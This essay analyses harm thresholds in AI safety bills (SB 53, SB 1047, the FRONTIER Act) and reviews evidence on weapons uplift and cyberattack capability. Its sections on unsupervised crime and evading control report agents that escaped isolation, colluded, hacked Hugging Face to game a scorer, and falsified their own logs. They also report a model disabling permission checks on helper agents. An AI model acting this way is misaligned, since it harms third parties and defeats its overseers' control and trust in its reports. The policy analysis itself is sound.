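In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It caused more than $10 billion in total damage, according to a White House assessment. The software made data permanently unreadable, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. NotPetya would probably pass SB 53's damage threshold if a court treated the whole outbreak as a single incident, because only a tenth of the estimated cost would have to be property damage.

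The February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, cost its owner, UnitedHealth Group, about $3 billion that year. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million, which would count as a loss of property, but much of the rest was lost business and the cost of restoring services. Whether the attack would meet the threshold depends on how much of the restoration costs a court accepts as property damage.

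Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars for about five weeks after a cyberattack in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion, or roughly $2.5 billion. Most of that was lost production at the carmaker and its suppliers. The attack would meet the threshold if lost income counts, but probably not otherwise.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident. The security company sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that insures against outages, estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Most of this loss again came from interruption, and the computers worked normally once technicians had removed the faulty file. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 11 percent that day, reducing the company's value by about $9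 billion, but none of that decline would count as damage under SB 53.

So the headline figures make SB 53's damage threshold look lower than it is. All four events cost more than $1 billion, but on a narrow reading of "property", NotPetya in 2017 is the only one that probably passed the threshold. Whether the three later events passed depends on the accounting. These events don't show that cyberattacks cross the threshold every year, as a defender of the bill might claim, but they do put it within the range of ordinary corporate disasters.

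### Industrial accidents

The fertilizer depot explosion in West, Texas, in 2013 killed 15 people and injured more than 260, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Insured losses were about $230 million, far below $1 billion. Whether the explosion would meet SB 53's casualty threshold depends on how many of the injuries were serious, a term the bill does not define. With 15 dead, 36 serious injuries would be enough.

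The 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut meets both the casualty and the damage thresholds. It killed more than 200 people and injured thousands, and the World Bank estimated the physical damage at between $3.8 billion and $4.6 billion. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, many times the casualty threshold. But gas does little damage to buildings, and the company's $470 million settlement with the Indian government was for injury and death.

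| Event | More than 50 dead or seriously injured? | More than $1 billion in property damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles wildfires, 2025 | Not on deaths alone | Yes |
| March tornado outbreak, 2025 | Not on deaths alone | Yes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No | Probably |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | No | Unclear |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No | Only if lost income counts |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | No | Only if lost income counts |
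| West, Texas, 2013 | If at least 36 injuries were serious | No |
| Beirut, 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Yes | Probably not |

The "No" entries for cyberattacks are based on the casualties attributed to each attack. If an attack takes down a hospital's systems, the hospital may treat patients late and some may die as a result, but researchers struggle to trace such deaths to a particular attack.

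### The distance from 50 deaths to extinction

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so 50 deaths would be roughly one for every 160 million people. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many, a difference of eight orders of magnitude.

A disaster that almost everyone would call catastrophic can still fall far short of extinction. Governments have reported about seven million Covid-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, which is about 140,000 times SB 53's casualty figure. Extinction would kill more than a thousand times as many people as that.

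The $1 billion damage figure is also small relative to the world economy, which produces more than $100 trillion a year, or about $1 billion every five minutes.

### Whether 50 people and $1 billion weigh the same

A law that treats two harms as alternatives suggests that they are about equally serious. U.S. government agencies have a standard measure for comparing deaths with money, the "value of a statistical life," which they use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This is the current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for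 prices and incomes.

At that value, 50 deaths come to $710 million and 100 deaths to $1.42 billion, so $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths. The 100-person threshold in California's July 2025 draft was therefore somewhat higher than the damage threshold, and the enacted law's 50-person threshold is somewhat lower. SB 1047's $500 million threshold was equivalent to between 36 and 37 deaths at the department's 2024 value.

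The casualty and damage thresholds match much worse when the casualties are injuries. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, but the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) treats injuries separately from fatalities, and any such scale values an injury at less than a death. If a serious injury counts for a tenth of a death, an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would amount to about $72 million, less than a tenth of the damage threshold. In the mildest qualifying cases, the law therefore applies at a much lower level of harm to people than to property.

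Nothing suggests that legislators did this calculation. It shows only that, for deaths, the two figures are of the same order of magnitude. A critic who thinks $1 billion is an ordinary sum for a large accident can't consistently call 50 deaths apocalyptic.

### Where the numbers came from

In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives no reason for setting the thresholds at 50 people or $1 billion, but it does explain the bill's list of conduct. A working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 had advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what older technology such as search engines already made possible. The committee argues that helping with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack once took expert knowledge, and that frontier models can now supply it. That is a reason to single out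 those acts, but it would equally support a threshold of 20 or 500 deaths.

The analysis also lists 13 ways in which amendments narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The cut in the casualty figure from 100 to 50 isn't on the list, which makes sense because it made the law broader. The analysis summarizes catastrophic risks as those causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which omits serious injuries. Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) has "50+ deaths or serious injuries", although the bill requires more than 50. This imprecision suggests that the number probably wasn't derived from anything.

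Two Illinois General Assembly bills, *HB3506* and the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, pair the same $1 billion with about 100 people. These look like round numbers that drafters copied and adjusted. Lofgren's "arbitrary" is fair if she meant the harm figures.

Laws often use arbitrary numbers, because a legislature has to set the threshold somewhere and no calculation will favor 50 over 45 or 60. NOAA's $1 billion cut-off is a round number too. The complaint that the figure is arbitrary would be serious if a small change in it greatly changed what the law covered, but nobody has shown that here. The complaint also conflicts with the doomer charge, because a number chosen without any particular reasoning isn't evidence that drafters reasoned from extinction.

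### What inflation does to the figures

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's yearly inflation adjustment. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and the Illinois law also use a flat $1 billion in their definitions. The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives text) lists inflation as a reason to raise the coverage thresholds, but not the harm thresholds.

As prices rise, the $1 billion damage threshold will slowly become easier to meet than the casualty threshold, which stays at 50 deaths. The Department of Transportation's value of a life has grown by about 3.5 percent a year since 2012, when it was $9.1 million. If that growth continues, the value will reach $20 million around 2035, making 50 deaths equivalent to $1 billion in damage. After that, the casualty threshold will represent the larger harm.

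Inflation erodes the threshold slowly, and growth in the value of what can be destroyed may matter more. Even after NOAA adjusted for inflation, billion-dollar weather disasters rose from about three a year in the 1980s to around 20 now, according to The Independent. Climate change and the growing amount of property in harm's way are both partly responsible. As companies run more of their business on shared software, a single failure can also cost more. Both trends lower the real threshold, moving it further from extinction and closer to routine accidents. Congress or the states could easily index the threshold if they want it to keep its present meaning.

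### What a low floor leaves open

A critic can accept all of these figures and still point out that the thresholds have no upper limit, so a small minimum doesn't show which part of the range the drafters were worried about.

A drafter who feared only extinction might prefer a low threshold. No agency could enforce a law after human extinction, so the law has to take effect at a smaller harm. A lower threshold also gives officials more occasions to act. In the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act guesses that its thresholds are "as low as they think they can get away with". This is speculation, but the motive it describes is consistent with the Act's threshold.

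The reply is stronger against the FRONTIER Act than against the state laws. The federal bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking both "probability and magnitude" into account, so the size of a disaster still matters above the threshold. A 1-in-100 chance of 51 deaths is an expected loss of about half a life, while a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of about 8,200 lives. An auditor who took the second possibility seriously could find that it outweighed everything else, whether the threshold were 5 deaths or 5,000. The critic's objection here is therefore to the weighing clause.

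The reply defends the critic against a bad inference, but it doesn't restore the original claim that the number itself reveals the drafters' motives. Someone afraid of extinction and someone afraid of another Beirut could both choose the same number, so it is poor evidence of which fear the drafters had. If anything, the move from 100 people to 50 slightly suggests the second, since it added only disasters with between 51 and 100 casualties.

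The committee's papers provide better evidence about motives. In a passage on loss of control, its analysis of SB 53 cites the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and notes that experts disagree considerably about how large the risk from rogue AI is. The registered supporters include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory, but also Common Sense Media, the state's federation of labor unions and a district council of iron workers.

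## Checking whether the listed scenarios are speculative

In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 agreed with its critics that AI models could not yet cause the harms the bill covered. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the bill's campaign site, listed the dangers as AI-made weapons of mass destruction and $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crime. It called these "extreme capabilities that models currently do not possess", but said models trained in "the next couple of years" might have them. The bill therefore rested on a forecast about a period that has now passed, and critics who called its scenarios science fiction were disputing that forecast.

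Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, gave one of the more careful statements of the opposing view in September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. In Stanford Law School's interview *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated". He thought most people who worried about it were confusing AI's ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. Lemley accepted that some AI projects, such as autonomous weapons systems, were dangerous, but he considered the bill's safeguards overkill for an AI that writes poetry. Here he overlooked the coverage threshold, which exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train.

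Tasks with a pass-or-fail result, such as breaking into a server, can test Lemley's main argument. A model that only sounded intelligent would do badly at them, because describing a break-in fluently isn't enough to succeed. His argument also does little to rebut the weapons scenario, which involves a person asking a model for help rather than a model going rogue.

Evidence for each scenario can come at three levels. A model may show the capability in a test, a similar incident may affect people in the real world who never agreed to take part, or a real incident may be large enough to pass the harm threshold. A test result is enough to show that a capability is real, but it is weak evidence of how often real harm will follow.

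None of the test reports, company disclosures and investigations discussed below records an incident that passed the harm threshold in any of the scenarios, though one could have happened without being recorded. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its models had broken into another company, and the victim of a human hacker may never learn which tools the hacker used.

### Help with weapons

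Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that earlier public studies with human participants had mostly tested written plans and information searches. A good plan may not help someone who can't keep cells alive in a dish, so they ran a trial in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

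The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and a larger share of them completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made people less successful.

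This trial is the best evidence a skeptic has on weapons. It compared participants who used AI with a group that had only the internet, so it measured the marginal risk that Newsom's working group stressed. AI helped modestly at most. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. These results fit Lemley's distinction between sounding intelligent and being intelligent rather well.

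However, only nine people completed the central tasks, so the researchers could have detected only a very large effect. They also tested models that are now more than a year old. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, reports that such models now far surpass experts with doctorates, who scored 38 percent, on written biology questions. It adds that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match a trained researcher's help in the laboratory, which is roughly what Hong and colleagues found.

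In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges that the model can't yet replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic holds this assessment "with some uncertainty". It sells the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with added safeguards against such uses, and treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having the same ability to help with known weapons.

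Anthropic uses these ratings to decide which safeguards to apply, so it has a reason to err on the side of caution. It also has a commercial reason to present its models as powerful. A randomized trial with 2026 models would be better evidence than either the company's assessment or the 2025 trial.

Known weapons matter more than novel ones for the bills. SB 53's weapons clause requires "expert-level assistance" but doesn't require the weapon to be new, and known weapons can kill far more than 50 people. A lawyer could still argue that help isn't expert-level if it falls short of replacing an expert. None of these sources reports that anyone has made or released such a weapon with a frontier model's help. The evidence on this scenario is test results that experts can reasonably interpret in different ways.

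### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed much more. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. SB 1047 was before the California legislature at that time. No model completed an expert-level task until April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time.

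Those tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links many steps. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it. In April, Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

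The AI Security Institute repeated the exercise with a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

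Both networks were easy targets because nobody was watching for intruders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but that the tests can't show how it would do against well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". That overstates the result, because the institute didn't test the model on a hardened network.

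OpenAI has published some evidence about harder targets. On September 1, 2026, it rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify its models' dangers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a general goal.

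In tests led by security experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it assembled 20 more recent ones. Astra still did much better on those than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

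Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes this as the first time any model has posed such a risk, but OpenAI's classification covers only its own models. OpenAI was also assessing a product it intended to sell, and breaking hardened software in a laboratory is easier than getting past a security team that can respond. The results are still hard to reconcile with Lemley's view, because an attack either works or doesn't, and a model can't simply repeat a flaw that nobody has found before.

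Developers try to keep these abilities away from criminals. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help. Such restrictions may not keep these abilities scarce for long, because the AI Security Institute found that one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was only 4 to 7 months behind the best models on cyber tasks.

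The institute's network tests don't quite match SB 53's clause on unsupervised crime, because its staff told the models to attack and then left them to carry out the steps. A court would have to decide whether a criminal who gives one instruction and walks away is supervising the attack. The FRONTIER Act's clause on help with cyber weapons would make that question less important.

Earlier attacks show that damage on this scale is realistic, though NotPetya caused it in 2017 without a frontier model. The clearest incident involving frontier models, in July 2026, did far less harm.

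### Unsupervised crime

Ars Technica likened a model acting on its own to science fiction. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are running copies of a model that work through tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

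Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, and they were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. They already had the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its scorer made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

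The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI reports no injuries and gives no figure for financial damage. It didn't notice the attack while it was happening. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

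This conduct fits SB 53's unsupervised-crime clause closely, although the harm was far too small to meet the full definition. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's staff were overseeing the test because they had started it, but oversight that misses an attack lasting several days is hard to call meaningful. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had reported the matter to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. That may matter to a prosecutor, but the clause doesn't require malice for a cyberattack.

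The evidence covers only the cyberattack part of the clause. None of these accounts describes a model that killed, assaulted or extorted anyone without supervision. The nearest thing to theft is the agents' copying of data from Hugging Face.

### Evading control

Researchers knew well before 2024 that AI systems sometimes do things their designers didn't intend. OpenAI's account of the breach describes a program from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but instead exploited a gap in the scoring rules by collecting the same targets over and over for points. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI identifies it as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. In 2026, the agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

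Those agents evaded their developer's control, in the ordinary sense of the words, and had been doing so for some time. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what was happening. METR also found that agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained successful falsifications, all small. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly thought would read those records.

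Critics can fairly say that this falls well short of the escape they meant when they mentioned Skynet. The agents were trying to get credit on a test, and METR's summary contains no sign of a plan to survive or seize power. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on July 19 and quarantined the main model's weights. It regained control of its agents, whereas an existential catastrophe would require an irreversible loss of control.

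Later tests suggest that developers can reduce this behavior. OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after the breach and trained Astra with that kind of failure in mind, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

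Anthropic found milder examples among the models its own staff use. Its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and launching helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it reviewed. The model was trying to finish users' tasks and showed no independent goal. But Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

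### How a skeptic can read the same evidence

Some people who studied the breach closely found it less alarming than the headlines suggested. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, somewhat cautiously.

The test conditions support the view that OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly and that the remedy is better isolation and monitoring. On this view, the incident does not call for a theory about machines turning on their makers. OpenAI had asked its models to attack software, reduced their safeguards and let some of them reason for far longer than its commercial products can. It also gave them problems that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were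 among those 198. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

The investigation is also open to question. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had so much material to analyze that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as "often unreliable". METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. These limits call for caution about the exact counts and about why OpenAI's models acted as they did. But they cast little doubt on the central fact, since OpenAI admits that its models attacked another company without being told to.

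The deflationary reading is probably right about motives, and it supports Lemley's doubts about AI with hostile aims of its own. But under that reading the breach is still a serious accident, which is among the things SB 53 is meant to cover. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers to improve a test score would do the same damage as one that did so to hurt patients.

Skeptics have a stronger case about scale. The breach hurt nobody, as far as these accounts show, and the UK tests involved no defenders. The institute also notes that defenders are using recent models to find flaws in their own software. Better attacks might therefore lead to better security rather than larger disasters.

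Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in a September 2026 essay that within a year a similar incident could lead to AI "taking over the entire internet", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). This is a forecast, like the campaign site's in 2024, and it goes far beyond any incident that OpenAI or METR has documented. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to calls for an emergency session of Congress by saying, "We don't need everyone to panic right now". In the remarks the newspaper quotes, he warned about losing a race with China and didn't dispute that the breach had happened.

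## Deciding how likely a catastrophe must be before the law acts

A model that can break into hardened software might cause a billion-dollar disaster next year, or it might never cause one. The harm thresholds set how large a disaster must be, but none of the five bills sets a minimum probability. Nuclear regulators set numerical targets for reactor risk, while the AI bills rely on words such as "unreasonable", "foreseeable" and "material".

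### Reasonable care in SB 1047

The enrolled version of California's SB 1047 required developers to take "reasonable care" to stop their models from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also banned them from releasing a model or using it commercially if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm. Both phrases come from negligence law, in which courts consider how likely a harm was, how bad it would have been, and what it would have cost to prevent. A developer therefore didn't have to prove that its model was safe, and a remote risk wouldn't have blocked a release just because someone could describe it.

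Judge Learned Hand put this reasoning into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the loss. Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, quotes a blog commenter who applied the formula to the end of the world. If the loss is everything of value on Earth, P × L is infinite and no precaution is too expensive. Even with the loss capped at $100 trillion, a 10 percent chance of doom would justify precautions costing up to $10 trillion. Rinehart, who writes on technology policy, calls this absurd and blames the attempt to put such ideas into law.

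The absurdity comes mostly from assuming a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With a one-in-a-million chance, the same formula justifies spending at most $100 million, and only on a precaution that removes the whole risk. The commenter also conceded that real lawsuits would concern smaller disasters such as cyberattacks.

SB 1047 would have required courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, but they would have pointed a judge towards industry practice rather than estimates of how likely a catastrophe was. The drawback is that a developer's carelessness would look normal if its competitors were careless too.

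### "Foreseeable and material" risk

SB 53 and its successors put the likelihood test in the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material." "Foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could have anticipated, and "material" excludes risks too slight to matter. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase and defines neither word.

The word "material" is hardest to apply to a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. In everyday speech, a one-in-a-million risk is probably not material, however bad the outcome, but securities lawyers use the word differently. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of a possible merger to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court read the AI laws that way, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction could be material, because the expected toll would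 be thousands of lives. A critic who wants to keep extinction out of these laws would do better to ask for a definition of "material" than to challenge the figure of 50 people.

Developers make the first judgment about likelihood. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to publish the "risk thresholds" it uses to decide whether a model has a capability that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Two companies could therefore disagree about how likely a catastrophe must be, and outsiders could compare their thresholds.

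### The FRONTIER Act's benefit test

The FRONTIER Act adds a benefit test for developers in its highest tier, whose precautions must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Only foreseeable and material risks count as catastrophic, so purely speculative ones should be excluded from the comparison. This reduces the danger that a remote possibility of extinction will outweigh every other consideration, but only if "material" refers to probability alone.

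This test allows some risk, and in one way it is more lenient than reasonable care. A model that brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has an expected catastrophic loss of $5 billion passes. If a $10 million filter would halve that loss, the test doesn't require the developer to install it, whereas a court applying SB 1047 would probably call the omission careless. The test is stricter than reasonable care when the expected loss exceeds the benefits. A model with $1 billion in benefits and an expected loss of $2 billion fails, even if its developer has taken every available precaution.

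Private assessors, licensed by the Commerce Department, would apply the test and report at least every six months. The Act doesn't tell them how to value benefits or estimate probabilities, and each applicant for a license proposes its own metrics. An assessor must lose its license if a model it verified fails the test, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Excessive strictness isn't a listed ground for losing a license. Assessors therefore have a reason to be cautious, but they also have a reason to be lenient, because developers choose and hire them.

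The commerce secretary's power to suspend a model depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition concerns timing rather than likelihood. Read literally, a risk is "present" whenever a model could foreseeably cause a disaster, so "imminent" may add very little. The clause that grants the power also doesn't mention benefits. Anyone worried about officials acting on weak evidence has more reason to object to these provisions than to the harm threshold.

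### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can give governments a usable probability of extinction by AI. They consider how a forecaster might justify a figure to a skeptic. Car insurers extrapolate from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technology and politics.

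That leaves personal judgment, and people's estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right, because overestimating rare events barely hurts a forecaster's score. Someone who knew every true probability but never gave a figure below 1 percent would look almost perfect. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the error.

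Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such figures. They also argue, on democratic grounds, that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unprecedented events can still help policymakers. More awkwardly for Narayanan and Kapoor, a reader commenting on the essay pointed out that they also claim restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. It is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

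That argument is much weaker for harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Cyberattacks, explosions and chemical releases of that size have happened, so forecasters can extrapolate from past cases, and insurers already sell cover against them. These forecasts needn't involve superintelligence, the main unknown in forecasts of extinction. Forecasters can also test their accuracy on smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, without waiting until the end of the century.

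Nobody has a good estimate of how much frontier models add to the ordinary rate of such disasters. No frontier-model disaster above the threshold has been recorded, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the true chance were 10 percent a year, the chance of two years without one would be 81 percent. Ruling out a 10 percent yearly chance with 95 percent confidence would take 29 years without a disaster, and the models would be very different by then.

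So the objection applies in part. A legislator can't claim to know the yearly chance of a qualifying disaster, but that uncertainty is closer to an insurer's uncertainty about a new type of building than to a guess about extinction. The objection applies fully to the FRONTIER Act's benefit test wherever that test includes the largest harms. An assessor who used the experts' 12 percent would reach a very different conclusion from one who used 0.25 percent, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

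Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A duty to publish a safety plan might meet that standard. A power to suspend a model is harder to defend by that standard, since its drawbacks are justified only if the danger is real.

### Neglect and overreaction

Defenders of catastrophe laws can draw on legal scholarship that predates the AI bills. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the Duke law professor Jonathan Wiener argues that societies neglect rare disasters for three reasons. Few people can remember one, so the danger doesn't come to mind. People's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. The threat of lawsuits fails to deter companies, because they can't pay for losses beyond their assets, and after the worst disasters no court would be left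 to hear a claim.

Wiener thinks the best case for acting in advance is that people can't learn from experience with such disasters. This argument is strong for extinction but weak near the harm threshold. Aviation regulators made flying much safer by studying crashes, some of which killed about 50 people. The point about lawsuits is more useful to defenders of the bills. A company in the FRONTIER Act's lower tier might have revenue of little more than $50 million over three years and could do far more damage than it could pay for.

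Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that uncertainty doesn't excuse governments from comparing costs and benefits. For a disaster whose probability is unknown, he suggested calculating how likely it would have to be to justify what a government spends on preventing it, given the size of the possible loss. People can then argue about whether the true probability is higher or lower than that figure, which is easier than estimating it from scratch.

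Both sides can quote the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, whose *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) argues that people tend either to ignore the worst case or to fixate on it. Fixation leads to what he calls probability neglect. In one experiment he has discussed elsewhere, people would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of an electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. A legislator who pictured a rogue AI vividly enough might make the same mistake and treat a small chance almost as a certainty.

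Sunstein accepts precautions against catastrophes, including some whose probability nobody can calculate, but insists on weighing the downsides of those precautions. He argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle defeats itself, because regulation creates risks too. Delaying an AI model, for example, might delay a medicine that it would have helped to discover. His advice therefore supports a law against unlikely disasters only if the law also accounts for the harm that regulation can do. The FRONTIER Act's benefit test follows this advice, at least as written. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention benefits, so the case for that law has to rest on how little it requires of developers.

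### A former federal rule on unlikely catastrophes

Federal agencies faced a similar problem for decades under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires them to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Under a 1978 regulation, if scientists didn't yet understand a project's effects and the agency went ahead anyway, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

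In 1983 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality proposed guidance that would have applied these duties only to possible harms that passed an initial threshold of probability. Some commenters objected that this would weaken the study of unlikely but severe harms, and the Council withdrew the proposal. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) then replaced the worst-case requirement, which it said could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". The new rule required agencies to consider catastrophic effects even if their probability was low. Their analysis needed support from "credible scientific evidence", and it had to avoid "pure conjecture" and stay within the "rule of reason", a principle that courts used to excuse agencies from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences.

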